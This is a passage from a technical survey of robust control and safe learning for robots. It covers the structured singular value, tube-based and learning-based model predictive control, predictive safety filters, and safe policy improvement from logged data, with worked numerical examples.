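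μ(M) = 1 / min{ size of Δ : Δ has the allowed structure and det(I − MΔ) = 0 }.

The determinant is zero when a signal can circulate in the loop without input, so 1/μ is the size of the smallest structured error that destabilises the loop at that frequency. If no error with the allowed structure can destabilise the loop, μ is zero. The loop is stable for every structured error of norm at most 1 if and only if μ(M) < 1 at all frequencies. If the errors can have any structure, μ is the ordinary amplification and the test reduces to the small-gain condition.

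Engineers usually bound μ from above by changing the units of the signals, a method known as D-scaling. A matrix D rescales the signals and turns M into DMD⁻¹. If D commutes with every allowed Δ, the rescaling doesn't change the set of errors or the value of μ. But it does change the ordinary amplification, so

μ(M) ≤ the smallest amplification of DMD⁻¹ over all such D.

In NASA's example at 1 radian per second, M has diagonal entries of size 0.71 and a single off-diagonal entry of size 5. Measuring the first channel in larger and larger units shrinks the off-diagonal entry towards zero, and the bound falls from 5.1 to 0.71, the true value of μ. Finding the best D is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it reliably. The bound is exact for up to three separate complex error blocks but can be too high for four or more, so software also searches for a destabilising error, which gives a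 lower bound on μ.

A second NASA example shows why simpler margins are not enough. The plant has a lightly damped vibration at 13 radians per second, and the modelled frequency and damping may each be wrong by 20 per cent. One controller rolls off, meaning it responds weakly to fast signals. The other is twice as fast and uses a notch, a filter tuned to cancel the vibration.

| | Roll-off | Notch |
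|---|---|---|
| Largest gain factor tolerated | 5.54 | 2.31 |
| Phase lag tolerated | 55° | 65° |
| Error in vibration parameters tolerated | 63% | 3.7% |

The notch controller becomes unstable if the vibration is at 12.5 radians per second instead of 13 and its damping is slightly lower than assumed, even though both controllers look safe by the classical margins in the top two rows. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that gain and phase margins describe only particular changes in a single loop, whereas μ can account for several kinds of error at once.

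### Turning performance into a stability test

A stable loop may still perform badly, so designers also want a limit on the error for every plant in the set. Packard and Doyle's main loop theorem turns this requirement into another stability test.

By the small-gain theorem, the amplification from disturbance to error is below 1 exactly when the loop stays stable with the error fed back to the disturbance through every system of norm at most 1. The designer therefore adds this fictitious block to the model error and computes μ for the two together. If μ is below 1, every plant in the set is stable and meets the performance target. The proof splits the determinant for the enlarged loop into two factors. One can be zero only if the model error destabilises the plant, and the other only if the perturbed loop amplifies some disturbance by 1 or more.

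In the scalar example, let S = 1/(1 + P̂K) be the fraction of a command that remains as tracking error, and let W₂ be a weight that sets the target |W₂S| < 1. The worst model error multiplies S by 1/(1 − |W₁T|), so the test becomes

|W₁T| + |W₂S| < 1 at every frequency.

Dahleh and colleagues set W₂ to 13.15 for frequencies up to 1 radian per second and to zero above that. The test succeeds, which guarantees a tracking error below 7.6 per cent up to that frequency for every plant in the set. The nominal error at 1 radian per second is 6.7 per cent, so the model error adds little to the tracking error there.

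In another of NASA's examples, model error degrades performance much more, even though the loop would stay stable if that error were 2.2 times as large as assumed. Within the assumed range, the worst amplification from command to error is 2.16, compared with 1.13 for the nominal model.

Designing a controller to minimise μ is harder than testing a given one. The usual method, DK-iteration, alternates between finding the best controller for fixed signal units and finding the best units for that controller. Each step is tractable, but the alternation may not reach the best combination. Packard and Doyle noted in 1993 that nobody had found a convex method for optimising both together.

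### When the unknowns are real numbers

The errors so far have been complex numbers, because they could shift a signal's phase as well as its size. Errors in masses and friction coefficients must be real, and this restriction makes μ much harder to compute.

In *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable*, Fu proves that even deciding whether real μ is zero is NP-hard. He turns a logical formula into a polynomial that equals zero only at true-or-false assignments that satisfy the formula, then constructs a matrix M for which det(I − ΔM) is that polynomial. If no assignment satisfies the formula, no error Δ can make the determinant zero, so μ is zero.

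Unless P = NP, therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate real μ to within any factor, even one that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. An estimate guaranteed to be within some factor of μ would be zero exactly when μ is zero, so computing it would solve the NP-hard problem of deciding whether μ is zero. For complex errors, deciding whether μ < 1 is also NP-hard, but D-scaling gives an upper bound that exceeds μ by at most a factor proportional to the size of the matrix.

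These results concern worst cases. In the notch example, NASA's software bounded the tolerance to real-valued errors between 0.186 and 0.187 of the assumed range. A designer can also treat real parameters as complex and use D-scaling, which gives a valid certificate that may be pessimistic. Robust Markov decision processes involve a similar choice between an exact but intractable set and a larger one that is easier to handle.

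### What the certificate covers

The strongest argument for this approach is that it covers dynamics missing from the model as well as wrong parameters. The simulation lemma and robust Markov decision processes both assume that the plant has the same states as the model. Here Δ can have any number of additional states, so it can represent a flexible leg or a slow motor as a stable system with a bounded effect at each frequency. The error bound can also vary with frequency, whereas a single worst-case one-step error applies equally to slow and fast motion.

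The small-gain condition also guarantees stability, ruling out instability however long it would take to develop. A lower bound on discounted return may not rule out a fall long after the effective horizon because, as the first section showed, such a fall barely changes the return.

However, the certificate depends on a linear nominal model. An engineer can linearise a robot's dynamics around a standing posture, but the resulting model holds only near that posture and does not describe a foot hitting the ground or a motor at its torque limit. Stability also does not imply a useful return. The theorems above require Δ to be stable, so an unmodelled vibration that grows on its own is outside the set.

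The engineer also chooses the weights, and computing μ does not test whether they are large enough for the real plant. If μ never exceeds 0.5, the loop tolerates any error smaller than twice |W₁|, but if the plant's relative error is larger than that at some frequency, stability is not guaranteed. Tests can show that a set is too small. A later section asks whether they can ever show that it is large enough. Making the weights very large can also be unsafe. *Physical AI* warns that excessive conservatism is hazardous if it leaves a vehicle unable to manoeuvre fast enough to avoid a collision.

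### Certifying neural-network controllers

A neural network is nonlinear, so the tests above don't apply to it directly. In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) treat the network's nonlinear parts as if they were uncertain too. They separate the activation functions, which are the simple nonlinear functions applied inside each unit, from the linear operations that connect the units. They then analyze stability using only inequalities that each activation function satisfies.

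For example, the graph of tanh lies between the lines through the origin with slopes 0 and 1, so its input v and output w satisfy w(v − w) ≥ 0. If v stays between −0.6 and 0.6, the lower slope rises to 0.895, which gives much tighter bounds. An integral quadratic constraint generalises this inequality by requiring a quadratic expression in filtered inputs and outputs to have a non-negative sum over time, so it can also describe delays and unmodelled dynamics. For a model error with input p, output q and norm at most 0.1, one such constraint is that the sum of 0.01|p|² − |q|² over time is never negative.

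Yin and colleagues then look for a quadratic function of the state that decreases at every step for any signals consistent with the constraints. The search is a convex problem known as a linear matrix inequality. A solution gives an ellipsoid of starting states from which the plant always returns to equilibrium. The solution must also ensure that the inputs to the activation functions stay in the assumed range.

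The method was tested on a pendulum with two states and on steering a car with four states at 28 metres per second. Each controller was a neural network with two layers of 32 tanh units, trained by reinforcement learning. The car analysis allowed for unmodelled steering dynamics of norm up to 0.1. Constraints linking each unit's behaviour at successive steps enlarged the volume of the certified region by about 85 per cent, but they add one state per unit to the analysis, which makes 64 extra states for the car.

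Replacing a known curve with an inequality also discards information, which makes the analysis conservative, as *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) acknowledges. Junnarkar and colleagues avoid much of this conservatism by using quadratic constraints only for the unknown part of the plant. For the known nonlinearities, they use the program α,β-CROWN, which divides the state space into boxes and bounds the functions in each box. During training, they search for states and disturbances that violate the certificate, then adjust both the controller and the certificate to remove the violations.

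Their plant is a simulated pendulum with two states, and the controller has two states of its own and eight nonlinear units. When they certified a limit on how much disturbances are amplified, the method covered a region 78 times larger than a linear matrix inequality did. Most of this gain came from the better verification, since the original controller's certified region was 51 times larger before any training. In a test where the motor's output could be wrong by up to 25 per cent, the region was ten times larger. The procedure took 115 minutes in that test, compared with about two seconds for the matrix inequality.

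The 25 per cent bound is far wider than the margin in Doyle's example, but it limits the error at each instant in proportion to the command at that instant. It therefore excludes delay, because a delayed motor can still produce torque when the current command is zero. Junnarkar and colleagues leave extending the analysis to integral quadratic constraints for future work.

Another approach is to restrict the controller so that training cannot make the loop unstable. *React to Surprises* (2025) does this by using the small-gain theorem to limit how much the learned component amplifies its input. In tests with a pole of uncertain mass, the restricted network remained stable and close to optimal over the whole range of masses, while a less restricted one became unstable when the pole was light. Applying the same limit at all frequencies, instead of weighting it by frequency, worsened performance,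 so the engineer's choice of weight still matters.

In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) instead train a controller first and accept it only if it passes separate checks. For linear plants, these checks can certify both stability and a bound on a discounted quadratic cost, which brings the guarantee closer to the return used in reinforcement learning.

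The tested plants are still much smaller than a legged robot such as Bolt, whose six joints alone have twelve state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. One way to handle larger systems is to design the controller for a compressed state. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026) proves that a controller with the smallest possible H-infinity norm in the learned, compressed model also stabilises the full linear system if the compression error is small enough. The proof uses a geometric series, as the small-gain argument does. To apply the result to a physical robot, a designer would still need to bound that error, and the proof does not cover nonlinear contact.

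## Keeping constraints satisfied with a learned model: robust model predictive control

A stable controller can still push a joint past its limit or fly a drone into a wall. Model predictive control (MPC) directly handles such limits, called constraints. At each step, the controller measures the state and uses a model to find the sequence of actions that minimizes an objective while satisfying every constraint over a short horizon, often ten to a hundred steps. It applies only the first action, then measures the state again and replans.

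Replanning corrects many of the model's errors, but some cause a failure before the controller can replan. If a plan passes 1 cm from a wall, an error of 2 cm in the first step can cause a collision. A smaller error may put the plant in a state from which no sequence of actions satisfies the constraints, so the next optimisation has no solution. Robust MPC prevents both failures by planning with a margin calculated from a bound on the model error.

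### The tube

Tube MPC is the usual way to calculate this margin. Suppose a cart must stay between −1 and 1 on a track and can move by at most 0.3 per step. The model predicts that action u takes the cart from x to x + u. The designer first bounds the one-step error by a number w, meaning that the real cart's next position is within w of x + u for every allowed position and action.

The next task is to find the region that the cart can reach around the planned path, which is the tube. Without corrections, the tube's half-width would grow by w per step, so with w = 0.1 it would cover the whole track after ten steps. The designer therefore adds a feedback rule that corrects half of any deviation from the plan. The closed loop multiplies each deviation by 0.5, and the half-width after i steps is

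rᵢ = w(1 + 0.5 + … + 0.5ⁱ⁻¹), which never exceeds 2w.

This is the geometric sum from the Lipschitz bound on error growth, with K = 0.5.

The designer then tightens the constraints by the tube's half-width, which for w = 0.1 is 0.1 after one step and 0.15 after two, and approaches 0.2. The plan must therefore stay within 0.9 of the centre one step ahead, 0.85 two steps ahead and about 0.8 far ahead, which keeps the cart itself within 1. The feedback also uses part of the action range. Correcting half of a 0.2 deviation takes an action of 0.1, which leaves 0.2 for the plan. At w = 0.3 the feedback takes up the whole action range, and at w = 0.5 the position limit also shrinks to zero.

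Finally, the plan must end in a terminal set, a region where a simple backup controller can keep the plant safe forever. Without one, a car's plan could end a moment before an unavoidable crash. For the cart, the region within 0.6 of the centre works with the backup rule u = −0.5x. In this region, the rule never needs an action above 0.3 and brings the cart to within 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 of the centre. The designer also tightens this set by the tube.

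### Why a plan always exists at the next step

Recursive feasibility means that if a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. The proof constructs the next plan from the old one by dropping the action already taken, keeping the rest with their feedback corrections, and appending one action from the backup controller.

Suppose the old plan put the cart at 0.85 in two steps' time, the furthest position allowed. After one step, model error has moved the cart at most 0.1 from the plan. The feedback halves this deviation during the next step, so the shifted plan puts the cart at 0.90 at most, which is the limit for a prediction one step ahead. The same calculation works at every later step, because the half-width grows from one step to the next by exactly the largest deviation that could remain. At the end of the plan, the backup controller's action keeps the cart in the terminal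 set. The optimiser may find a better plan, but this one is always available.

Like the small-gain condition, the guarantee involves no discount factor. The error bound only has to hold where the constraints are satisfied, because the controller keeps the plant there. The error may depend on the state, vary over time or come from unmodelled dynamics, as long as it never exceeds w.

A delay can easily break that condition. If the cart's motor responds one step late, the error is the difference between two successive commands, which can be as large as 0.6. That is far too large for the tube unless the model's state includes the pending command.

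For a nonlinear plant, the controller often predicts deviations by linearising the dynamics around the planned path. The linearisation error grows as the plant moves away from the path, so a wider tube allows larger errors, which require a still wider tube. Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger (2025), in *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback*, therefore choose the path, the feedback and the tube's width together. Their error bound is the largest disturbance plus a term proportional to the square of the deviation. They prove recursive feasibility and stability, assuming that the bound is valid and a suitable terminal set exists. In a simulated rocket landing, each iteration took 19.7 milliseconds on average. The method requires dynamics with two continuous derivatives, which excludes the impacts of a walking robot.

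Leeman and colleagues add that a designer can tune the error bound on sampled data instead of deriving it. The theorem then holds only if the tuned bound covers the worst error the plant will produce.

### A fixed model for safety and a learned one for performance

A learned model may predict the plant better than a fixed one, but it can also be badly wrong. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) uses both. The method assumes that the controller measures the full state and that the error of the fixed model, which is linear, lies in a known bounded set W for every state and action within the constraints. The controller uses the fixed model and W to build the tube and check the constraints, and uses the learned model to predict the cost. It runs each candidate sequence of actions through both models and picks the one with the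 lowest predicted cost among those that pass the constraint check. Errors in the learned model can therefore raise the true cost of the chosen plan without making it unsafe.

A tube built around the learned model would need a wider margin, unless the designer had a separate bound on that model's error. If the learned correction to the cart's position could be as large as 0.05, the plant might differ from the corrected model by as much as 0.15, instead of 0.1.

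The controller's actions converge in probability to those of an MPC that knows the true dynamics, provided that the learned model can represent the true error and the data cover the plant's behaviour thoroughly. The safety guarantee does not depend on either condition.

Aswani and colleagues argue that assuming a bounded error is not restrictive, because any continuous function is bounded on a bounded set. But this argument doesn't give the value of the bound, which the controller needs. They suggest computing W from the errors left over after fitting the model. In a simulation of a jet-engine compressor, they combined a proven bound on the linearisation error with a small margin they chose subjectively. The controller performed as well as an MPC that used the full nonlinear model, but took 0.9 seconds per step instead of 0.4.

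They also tested the method on hardware. On a four-rotor drone, they deliberately made the learning algorithm unstable so that it learned a wrong model, and the controller still kept the drone from crashing into the ground. In a single room, the method used up to 30 per cent less energy for heating and cooling than the existing thermostat control on warm days, and up to 70 per cent less on cooler days. They give no derivation of W for either test.

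### Error bounds from Gaussian processes

A single set W makes the controller allow for the worst error everywhere, even where it has plenty of data. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, gives a bound that varies with the state. Once fitted to data, it predicts the model error for each state and action, with a standard deviation that is small near the data and larger elsewhere. The designer corrects the model by the predicted error and uses some multiple β of the standard deviation as w.

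Suppose β = 3 for the cart. Where the standard deviation is 0.01, w is 0.03 and the plan can go as far as 0.94. Where the standard deviation is 0.1, w is 0.3 and the feedback needs the whole action range. The constraints therefore keep the cart near states with data until new measurements reduce the uncertainty elsewhere.

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) use such intervals to guarantee with high probability that the plant satisfies its constraints while it gathers data. A terminal set ensures that a safe action remains available at every step. They do not assume that the errors at successive steps are independent, because one unknown function produces all the errors, which may therefore all be in the same direction.

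The guarantee assumes that function is regular enough. In the standard theory, the designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the errors at two states resemble each other. The kernel defines a norm, which measures a function's size and roughness, and the theory assumes that the true error's norm is at most a known number B. The multiplier β increases with B, so underestimating B makes the intervals too narrow.

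*Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017), by Hewing and co-authors, instead treats the error as a random draw from the fitted Gaussian process and limits the probability of violating each constraint. The method approximates the distribution of future states to keep the computation fast, so the actual probability of a violation may differ from the chosen limit even if the Gaussian process describes the plant correctly.

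### Error bounds from set-membership identification

Set-membership identification derives an error bound from data without using probabilities. It assumes a known limit on the measurement noise and rules out every model that would need more noise than that to explain the data.

Suppose a plant multiplies its state by an unknown number θ at each step, and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.1. If the state starts at 1 and the next reading is 0.55, then θ is between 0.45 and 0.65. If it starts at 2 and the next reading is 1.1, then θ is between 0.5 and 0.6. The values consistent with all the data, here those from 0.5 to 0.6, form the feasible parameter set. A model with θ = 0.55 therefore has a one-step error of at most 0.05 for states up to 1.

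Using this bound in a tube gives a two-step error bound of 0.55 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.0775. This is too high because the tube applies the error bound for a state of 1 at both steps, although the state is at most 0.6 after the first step. A separate two-step predictor avoids this: θ² is between 0.25 and 0.36, so predicting 0.305 times the initial state gives an error of at most 0.055.

*Learning-based predictive control for linear systems* (2018) uses a separate predictor for each number of steps ahead. Fitting a one-step model to multi-step errors is not a convex problem, which makes a guaranteed bound hard to derive. *Robust multi-rate predictive control using multi-step prediction models learned from data* (Terzi, Farina and colleagues, 2021) uses the separate predictors and their bounds in a robust MPC for stable linear plants.

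The designer often doesn't know the noise limit. Lauricella and Fagiano (2020), in *Set Membership identification of linear systems with guaranteed simulation accuracy*, show how to estimate it for stable linear plants. If the assumed limit is too low, the unexplained prediction error approaches the difference between the true and assumed limits as the horizon grows. In a simulation with 10,000 data points and an assumed limit of 0.7, the unexplained error settled at 0.3. Adding the two gives the true limit of 1.0.

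A finite data set still tends to miss the worst case, so the calculated error bounds approach the true ones from below. Lauricella and Fagiano compensate by multiplying two of their estimates by factors that the user chooses, 1.2 and 1.1 in their example. When they left out the first factor, the errors on new data exceeded the bound that was supposed to be guaranteed. The proof derives the bound from the feasible set, but the user has to judge how far to enlarge that set.

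The controller can keep ruling out models while the plant runs, as in *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control with Worst-Case Cost* (2019). *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) extends this to plants whose sensors do not measure the full state. The tube can narrow as the controller uses measurements to rule out more models, but if the noise limit is incorrect, the controller could rule out the true model.

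### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter adds these protections to a controller that lacks them, such as a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter that checks each action the learned controller proposes. If some backup plan starts with that action and reaches a safe set while satisfying the tightened constraints, the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, it changes the action as little as necessary.

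Suppose the cart is at 0.7 and the learned controller proposes a move of 0.3. The model predicts a position of 1.0, but the tightened limit for the next step is 0.9, so the filter reduces the move to 0.2. If the cart were at 0.2 instead, the filter would leave the move of 0.3 unchanged.

The proof covers linear plants with additive disturbances and uses the robust MPC argument above, so the disturbances must stay within the set used for the tightening. For filters that use uncertain models, *Physical AI* lists tightened constraints, confidence sets for the uncertainty and an assumption that the plant can be stabilised. Together, these keep the constraints satisfied with a specified probability when the filter starts from a state where a backup plan exists. The filter also needs up-to-date state estimates and a fallback if the optimisation fails.

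Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can make a filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem with soft constraints, which can be violated at a penalty, so the problem always has a solution. That solution steers the plant back to states where the original filter works. This helps the plant recover from constraint violations but does not guarantee that it avoids them.

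### Hardware tests

In recent tests on physical robots, the margins for model error were mostly assumed or tuned. Srinivasan, Panse and Chou (2026), in *Planning to Learn*, flew a 35-gram Crazyflie drone 15 times with a tube controller that also learned how strongly the drone accelerates for a given thrust. The initial estimate was 13.5, with an assumed range of 11.5 to 15.5, but a separate measurement gave 12.26. Because the initial estimate was too high, the controller commanded too little thrust and the drone sank, but it recovered as the estimate converged after about 0.55 seconds. All 15 flights reached the goal, 2 metres to the side and 0.2 metres higher, without exceeding the thrust limit. The median planning time was 8 milliseconds, within the 50 milliseconds available.

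For that controller, Srinivasan and colleagues derive a bound on the error from linearising the drone's model, but they state limits on the remaining mismatch and disturbances, such as 0.004 for position, without deriving them. Their basic method does not include the terminal set needed for recursive feasibility, though they explain how to add it.

Their simulated car was inside the tube at 100 per cent of steps under the worst disturbances they tried when the tube included the linearisation error, and at 97.8 per cent when it did not. They also simulated a four-legged robot with model errors larger than the assumed bounds. The learning controller succeeded in 38 of 40 runs, while a version without learning remained stable in 24. A robust controller can therefore work well when the conditions of its theorem are not met, although the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

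Two other hardware studies replace the tube with a learned safety value, a number that estimates how far the robot is from an unavoidable violation. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested each method on a delivery robot in ten random obstacle layouts. The robot completed all ten with a filter based on the safety value. The same planner completed at most four without the filter, and the best unfiltered planner completed seven. The safety value occasionally fell slightly below zero, which should mean the robot was unsafe, but an extra margin around the obstacles prevented collisions.

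The second study, *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026), put the safety value inside the MPC of a seven-joint arm. The arm carried 7.5 kg, although the model assumed 6.8 kg. The arm stayed safe in 80 per cent of runs, compared with 30 per cent for an ordinary MPC and 40 per cent for a separate safety filter. The safety constraint included a buffer, set by choice to 0.05, which evidently did not guarantee safety.

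*Shield-Loco* (2026) used a predictive safety filter to choose where a four-legged Unitree Go2 placed its feet among obstacles. All hardware runs succeeded. The optimiser ran on an external computer and was sometimes slow, but a trained walking policy kept the robot upright by tracking the chosen footholds 50 times a second. The robot's balance therefore depended on both the policy and the filter.

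Designers can tune the tube more systematically by fitting it to the largest errors observed in calibration runs, as *From Data to Safe Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) does. In a physics simulator, a four-rotor drone stayed inside its tube while avoiding an obstacle. This is evidence that the tube was wide enough for that flight, but it does not prove a bound for a physical drone.

Protoulis and Alexandridis (2026) argue in *Robust Adaptive Lyapunov-Based MPC for Nonlinear Systems* that designers of nonlinear systems may not be able to get the error bounds that tubes require, and that the tightened constraints can leave no feasible plan. Their controller estimates the disturbance and the remaining model error during operation, then requires the first step of each plan to reduce a measure of tracking error. In tests on a physical four-rotor drone, it tracked changing orientations better than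 the alternatives they tried. The controller doesn't need a known error bound, but it relies on other assumptions, including that the external disturbance is bounded and nearly constant, which a sudden gust would violate.

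## Promising only to beat the controller already in use: safe policy improvement

A plant already in operation has a controller and usually a log of what that controller did. Its operator may only need to know that a new policy will perform at least as well as the current one, not how well it will perform. This guarantee is weaker than an absolute lower bound on performance, but it can hold even when that bound is too low to be useful.

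The baseline controller, π_B, may be hand-tuned, or it may be a policy from a simulator that now needs improving on the plant. Safe policy improvement means finding a policy π such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π, P) ≥ J(π_B, P) − ζ,

where δ is the permitted chance of error and ζ is the permitted loss. "Safe" here refers only to the return. If the baseline makes a robot fall once an hour, its replacement may do so too.

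### Comparing both controllers on the same plant

Suppose the uncertainty set contains two plants, one with low joint friction, as in the nominal model, and one with high friction.

| | Low friction | High friction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's return | 10 | 4 |
| Candidate's return | 12 | 5 |
| Improvement | 2 | 1 |

The candidate is better on both plants, but an engineer who compares its worst-case return, 5, with the baseline's nominal return, 10, will reject it. That comparison evaluates the two controllers on different plants. Even the baseline would fail it, because its own worst-case return is 4.

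Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, use the same model for both policies. They look for the policy that solves

max over policies π of min over models P′ in U of [ J(π, P′) − J(π_B, P′) ].

Regret is how far a policy falls short of the baseline, so this policy has the smallest worst-case regret. The candidate above scores 1. The baseline always scores 0, so the best score is never negative. If containment holds, the chosen policy therefore earns at least as much as the baseline on the plant.

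Petrik and colleagues give an example in which the absolute floor is almost useless. The baseline earns 10 or −10, depending on what happens in a poorly understood state. The candidate takes the same action there but makes a better decision in an earlier, well-understood state, so it earns 11 or −9. Its floor is −9, yet it beats the baseline by 1 in both cases because the uncertainty affects both policies equally.

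They also bound how far the chosen policy can fall short of the plant's best policy. The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, as in the simulation lemma, but it uses the average model error over the states that the best policy and the baseline visit, instead of the largest error anywhere. The shortfall also never exceeds the baseline's, whereas a policy planned as if the model were exact can do worse than the baseline.

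### Why the best improvement is hard to compute

Here the adversary chooses a single transition model to make the candidate do badly and the baseline do well, so it can no longer treat each state separately, even when the uncertainty set is rectangular. Where both policies take the same action, a change that hurts the candidate may also hurt the baseline. Whether the change helps the adversary depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which depends on the adversary's choices in other states.

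Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, even for an (s,a)-rectangular set and even when the candidate is fixed. Their proof encodes whether a logical formula can be satisfied, as does the proof for the real structured singular value.

The best policy may also have to randomise, which ordinary robust planning with a closed (s,a)-rectangular set never requires. Suppose the baseline earns 2 on one plant and 1 on another. One alternative policy earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 on both. Each beats the baseline on one plant and equals it on the other. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss earns 2.5 and 1.5 on average, which is 0.5 more than the baseline on each plant.

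The simplest approximation is to compute the ordinary robust policy and adopt it only if its worst-case return exceeds the baseline's best-case return. This test is valid but too conservative, and it would reject the candidate in the table.

Petrik and colleagues propose assuming that the model is exact for the baseline's actions. The baseline's return is then the same under every model in the set, so the problem becomes an ordinary robust Markov decision process, which can be solved in polynomial time. The assumption is plausible if the log contains plenty of data on those actions, but if it is wrong, the guarantee can fail. In a simulation of trading electricity with a battery, this method did best in most cases, averaged over five runs.

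Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) object in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that the assumption is very restrictive. If the baseline tries every action at least occasionally, the assumption removes all the uncertainty, and the method plans as if the whole model were exact.

### Scoring a new policy from old logs

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, do without a model. They use importance sampling, which multiplies the return of each logged run by a weight,

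w = [π(a₀ | s₀) / π_B(a₀ | s₀)] × [π(a₁ | s₁) / π_B(a₁ | s₁)] × …

A run counts for more if the candidate was more likely than the baseline to produce it. The weight is the ratio of those two probabilities, and the plant's transition probabilities appear in both, so they cancel and we don't need to know them. The expected value of a weighted return is exactly J(π, P), provided the baseline has some chance of taking every action the candidate might take.

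The weights depend only on the action probabilities, so the method also works when the sensors miss part of the state, as long as both policies act on the recorded measurements. The estimate remains valid even with an unmodelled motor delay, which would violate the assumptions of the simulation lemma.

To turn the estimate into a guarantee, Thomas and colleagues scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1 and cap each weighted return at a number c. With n runs, the lower bound on J(π, P) is

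mean − √(2v ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n−1)),

where the mean and the sample variance v are those of the capped values. Capping limits the effect of rare, enormous weights. It can only lower the mean, so the bound remains valid.

The operator adopts the candidate only if the bound is at least as high as the baseline's return. If the operator tested many candidates on the same data, a bad one could easily pass by luck. Thomas and colleagues therefore select one candidate using a fifth of the runs and test it on the rest.

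The method was tested on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. It could certify improvements with 900 runs, or 400 with extra protection against overfitting. With approximate bounds based on resampling the data, as few as 50 runs were enough. Fewer than 0.6 per cent of the policies that passed or failed were wrongly declared safe, against a permitted 5 per cent.

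Thomas's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), gives an example based on real data about website visitors and advertisements. The baseline's click rate was 0.432 per cent. The method used 100,000 logged runs to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the new policy's rate would be at least 0.447 per cent. The true rate was about 0.496 per cent, so the guaranteed improvement was roughly a quarter of the actual improvement.

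The confidence level, 1 − δ, applies to a single update. Over k updates, the chance that at least one is bad can be as high as kδ, according to *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017), which corrects the original paper's figure of 2δ. With δ = 0.05, the limit for ten updates is 50 per cent.

Long runs cause a more serious problem. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions by coin toss and the candidate always takes the first. A run's weight doubles at each step where they agree and becomes zero if they ever disagree. After 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds at 50 decisions a second, only about one run in a million has a non-zero weight. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, prove that the number of runs needed can grow as 2ᴴ for a task of H steps.

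Smaller changes to the policy only postpone the problem. If the candidate takes the first action with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the variance of the weight is about 50 after 100 steps. After 500 steps, or ten seconds, it exceeds 300 million.

One way to reduce the variance of importance sampling is to weight each reward only by the probability ratios of the actions that came before it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this does not always work in tasks of fixed length, although under some conditions the variance grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the length of the task. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) replaces the product of action ratios with the ratio of how often the two policies visit each state, which is hard to estimate because it depends on the unknown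 transition probabilities. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) uses learned models instead, which need far less data but give only approximate confidence bounds.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

SPIBB, a method from Laroche and colleagues, decides separately for each state and action whether the log contains enough data to justify a change. It estimates a nominal model P̂ from the observed frequencies and counts how often each action occurs in each state. If the count is below a threshold N∧, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. SPIBB gives the remaining probability to whichever well-sampled action has the highest estimated value, then re-evaluates the policy and repeats until the policy stops changing.

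Suppose the baseline in some state walks 60 per cent of the time, trots 38 per cent and gallops 2 per cent. A log with 1,000 visits to this state has about 600 walks, 380 trots and 20 gallops. With a threshold of 100, the new policy still gallops 2 per cent of the time, however good or bad those 20 gallops looked. The other 98 per cent goes to walking or trotting, whichever has the higher estimated value. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may drop a rare action but may not take it more often than the baseline does. It performed better in most of their tests, but it has no proven guarantee.

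For the original method, the permitted loss is

ζ = (4V_max/(1−γ)) √((2/N∧) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)) − [J(π, P̂) − J(π_B, P̂)],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and V_max is the largest possible size of a return. The first term allows for errors in the estimated probabilities, and the bracket is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. SPIBB guarantees a real improvement only if the predicted one exceeds the first term.

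Without relying on any predicted improvement, the threshold needed for a given ζ is

N∧ = 32V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ).

For a fixed V_max, this grows with the square of the effective horizon, a large improvement on the exponential growth possible with importance sampling. Even so, with 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and a permitted loss of a tenth of the maximum return, N∧ is about 100 million. At 50 decisions a second, that is 23 days of data on one action in one state.

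Users therefore choose a much smaller threshold by trial and error. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares where the baseline earned 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. With one of their thresholds, 20, and δ = 0.1, the formula permits a loss of about 126, although no return can exceed 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing, and the evidence for SPIBB at such thresholds is experimental.

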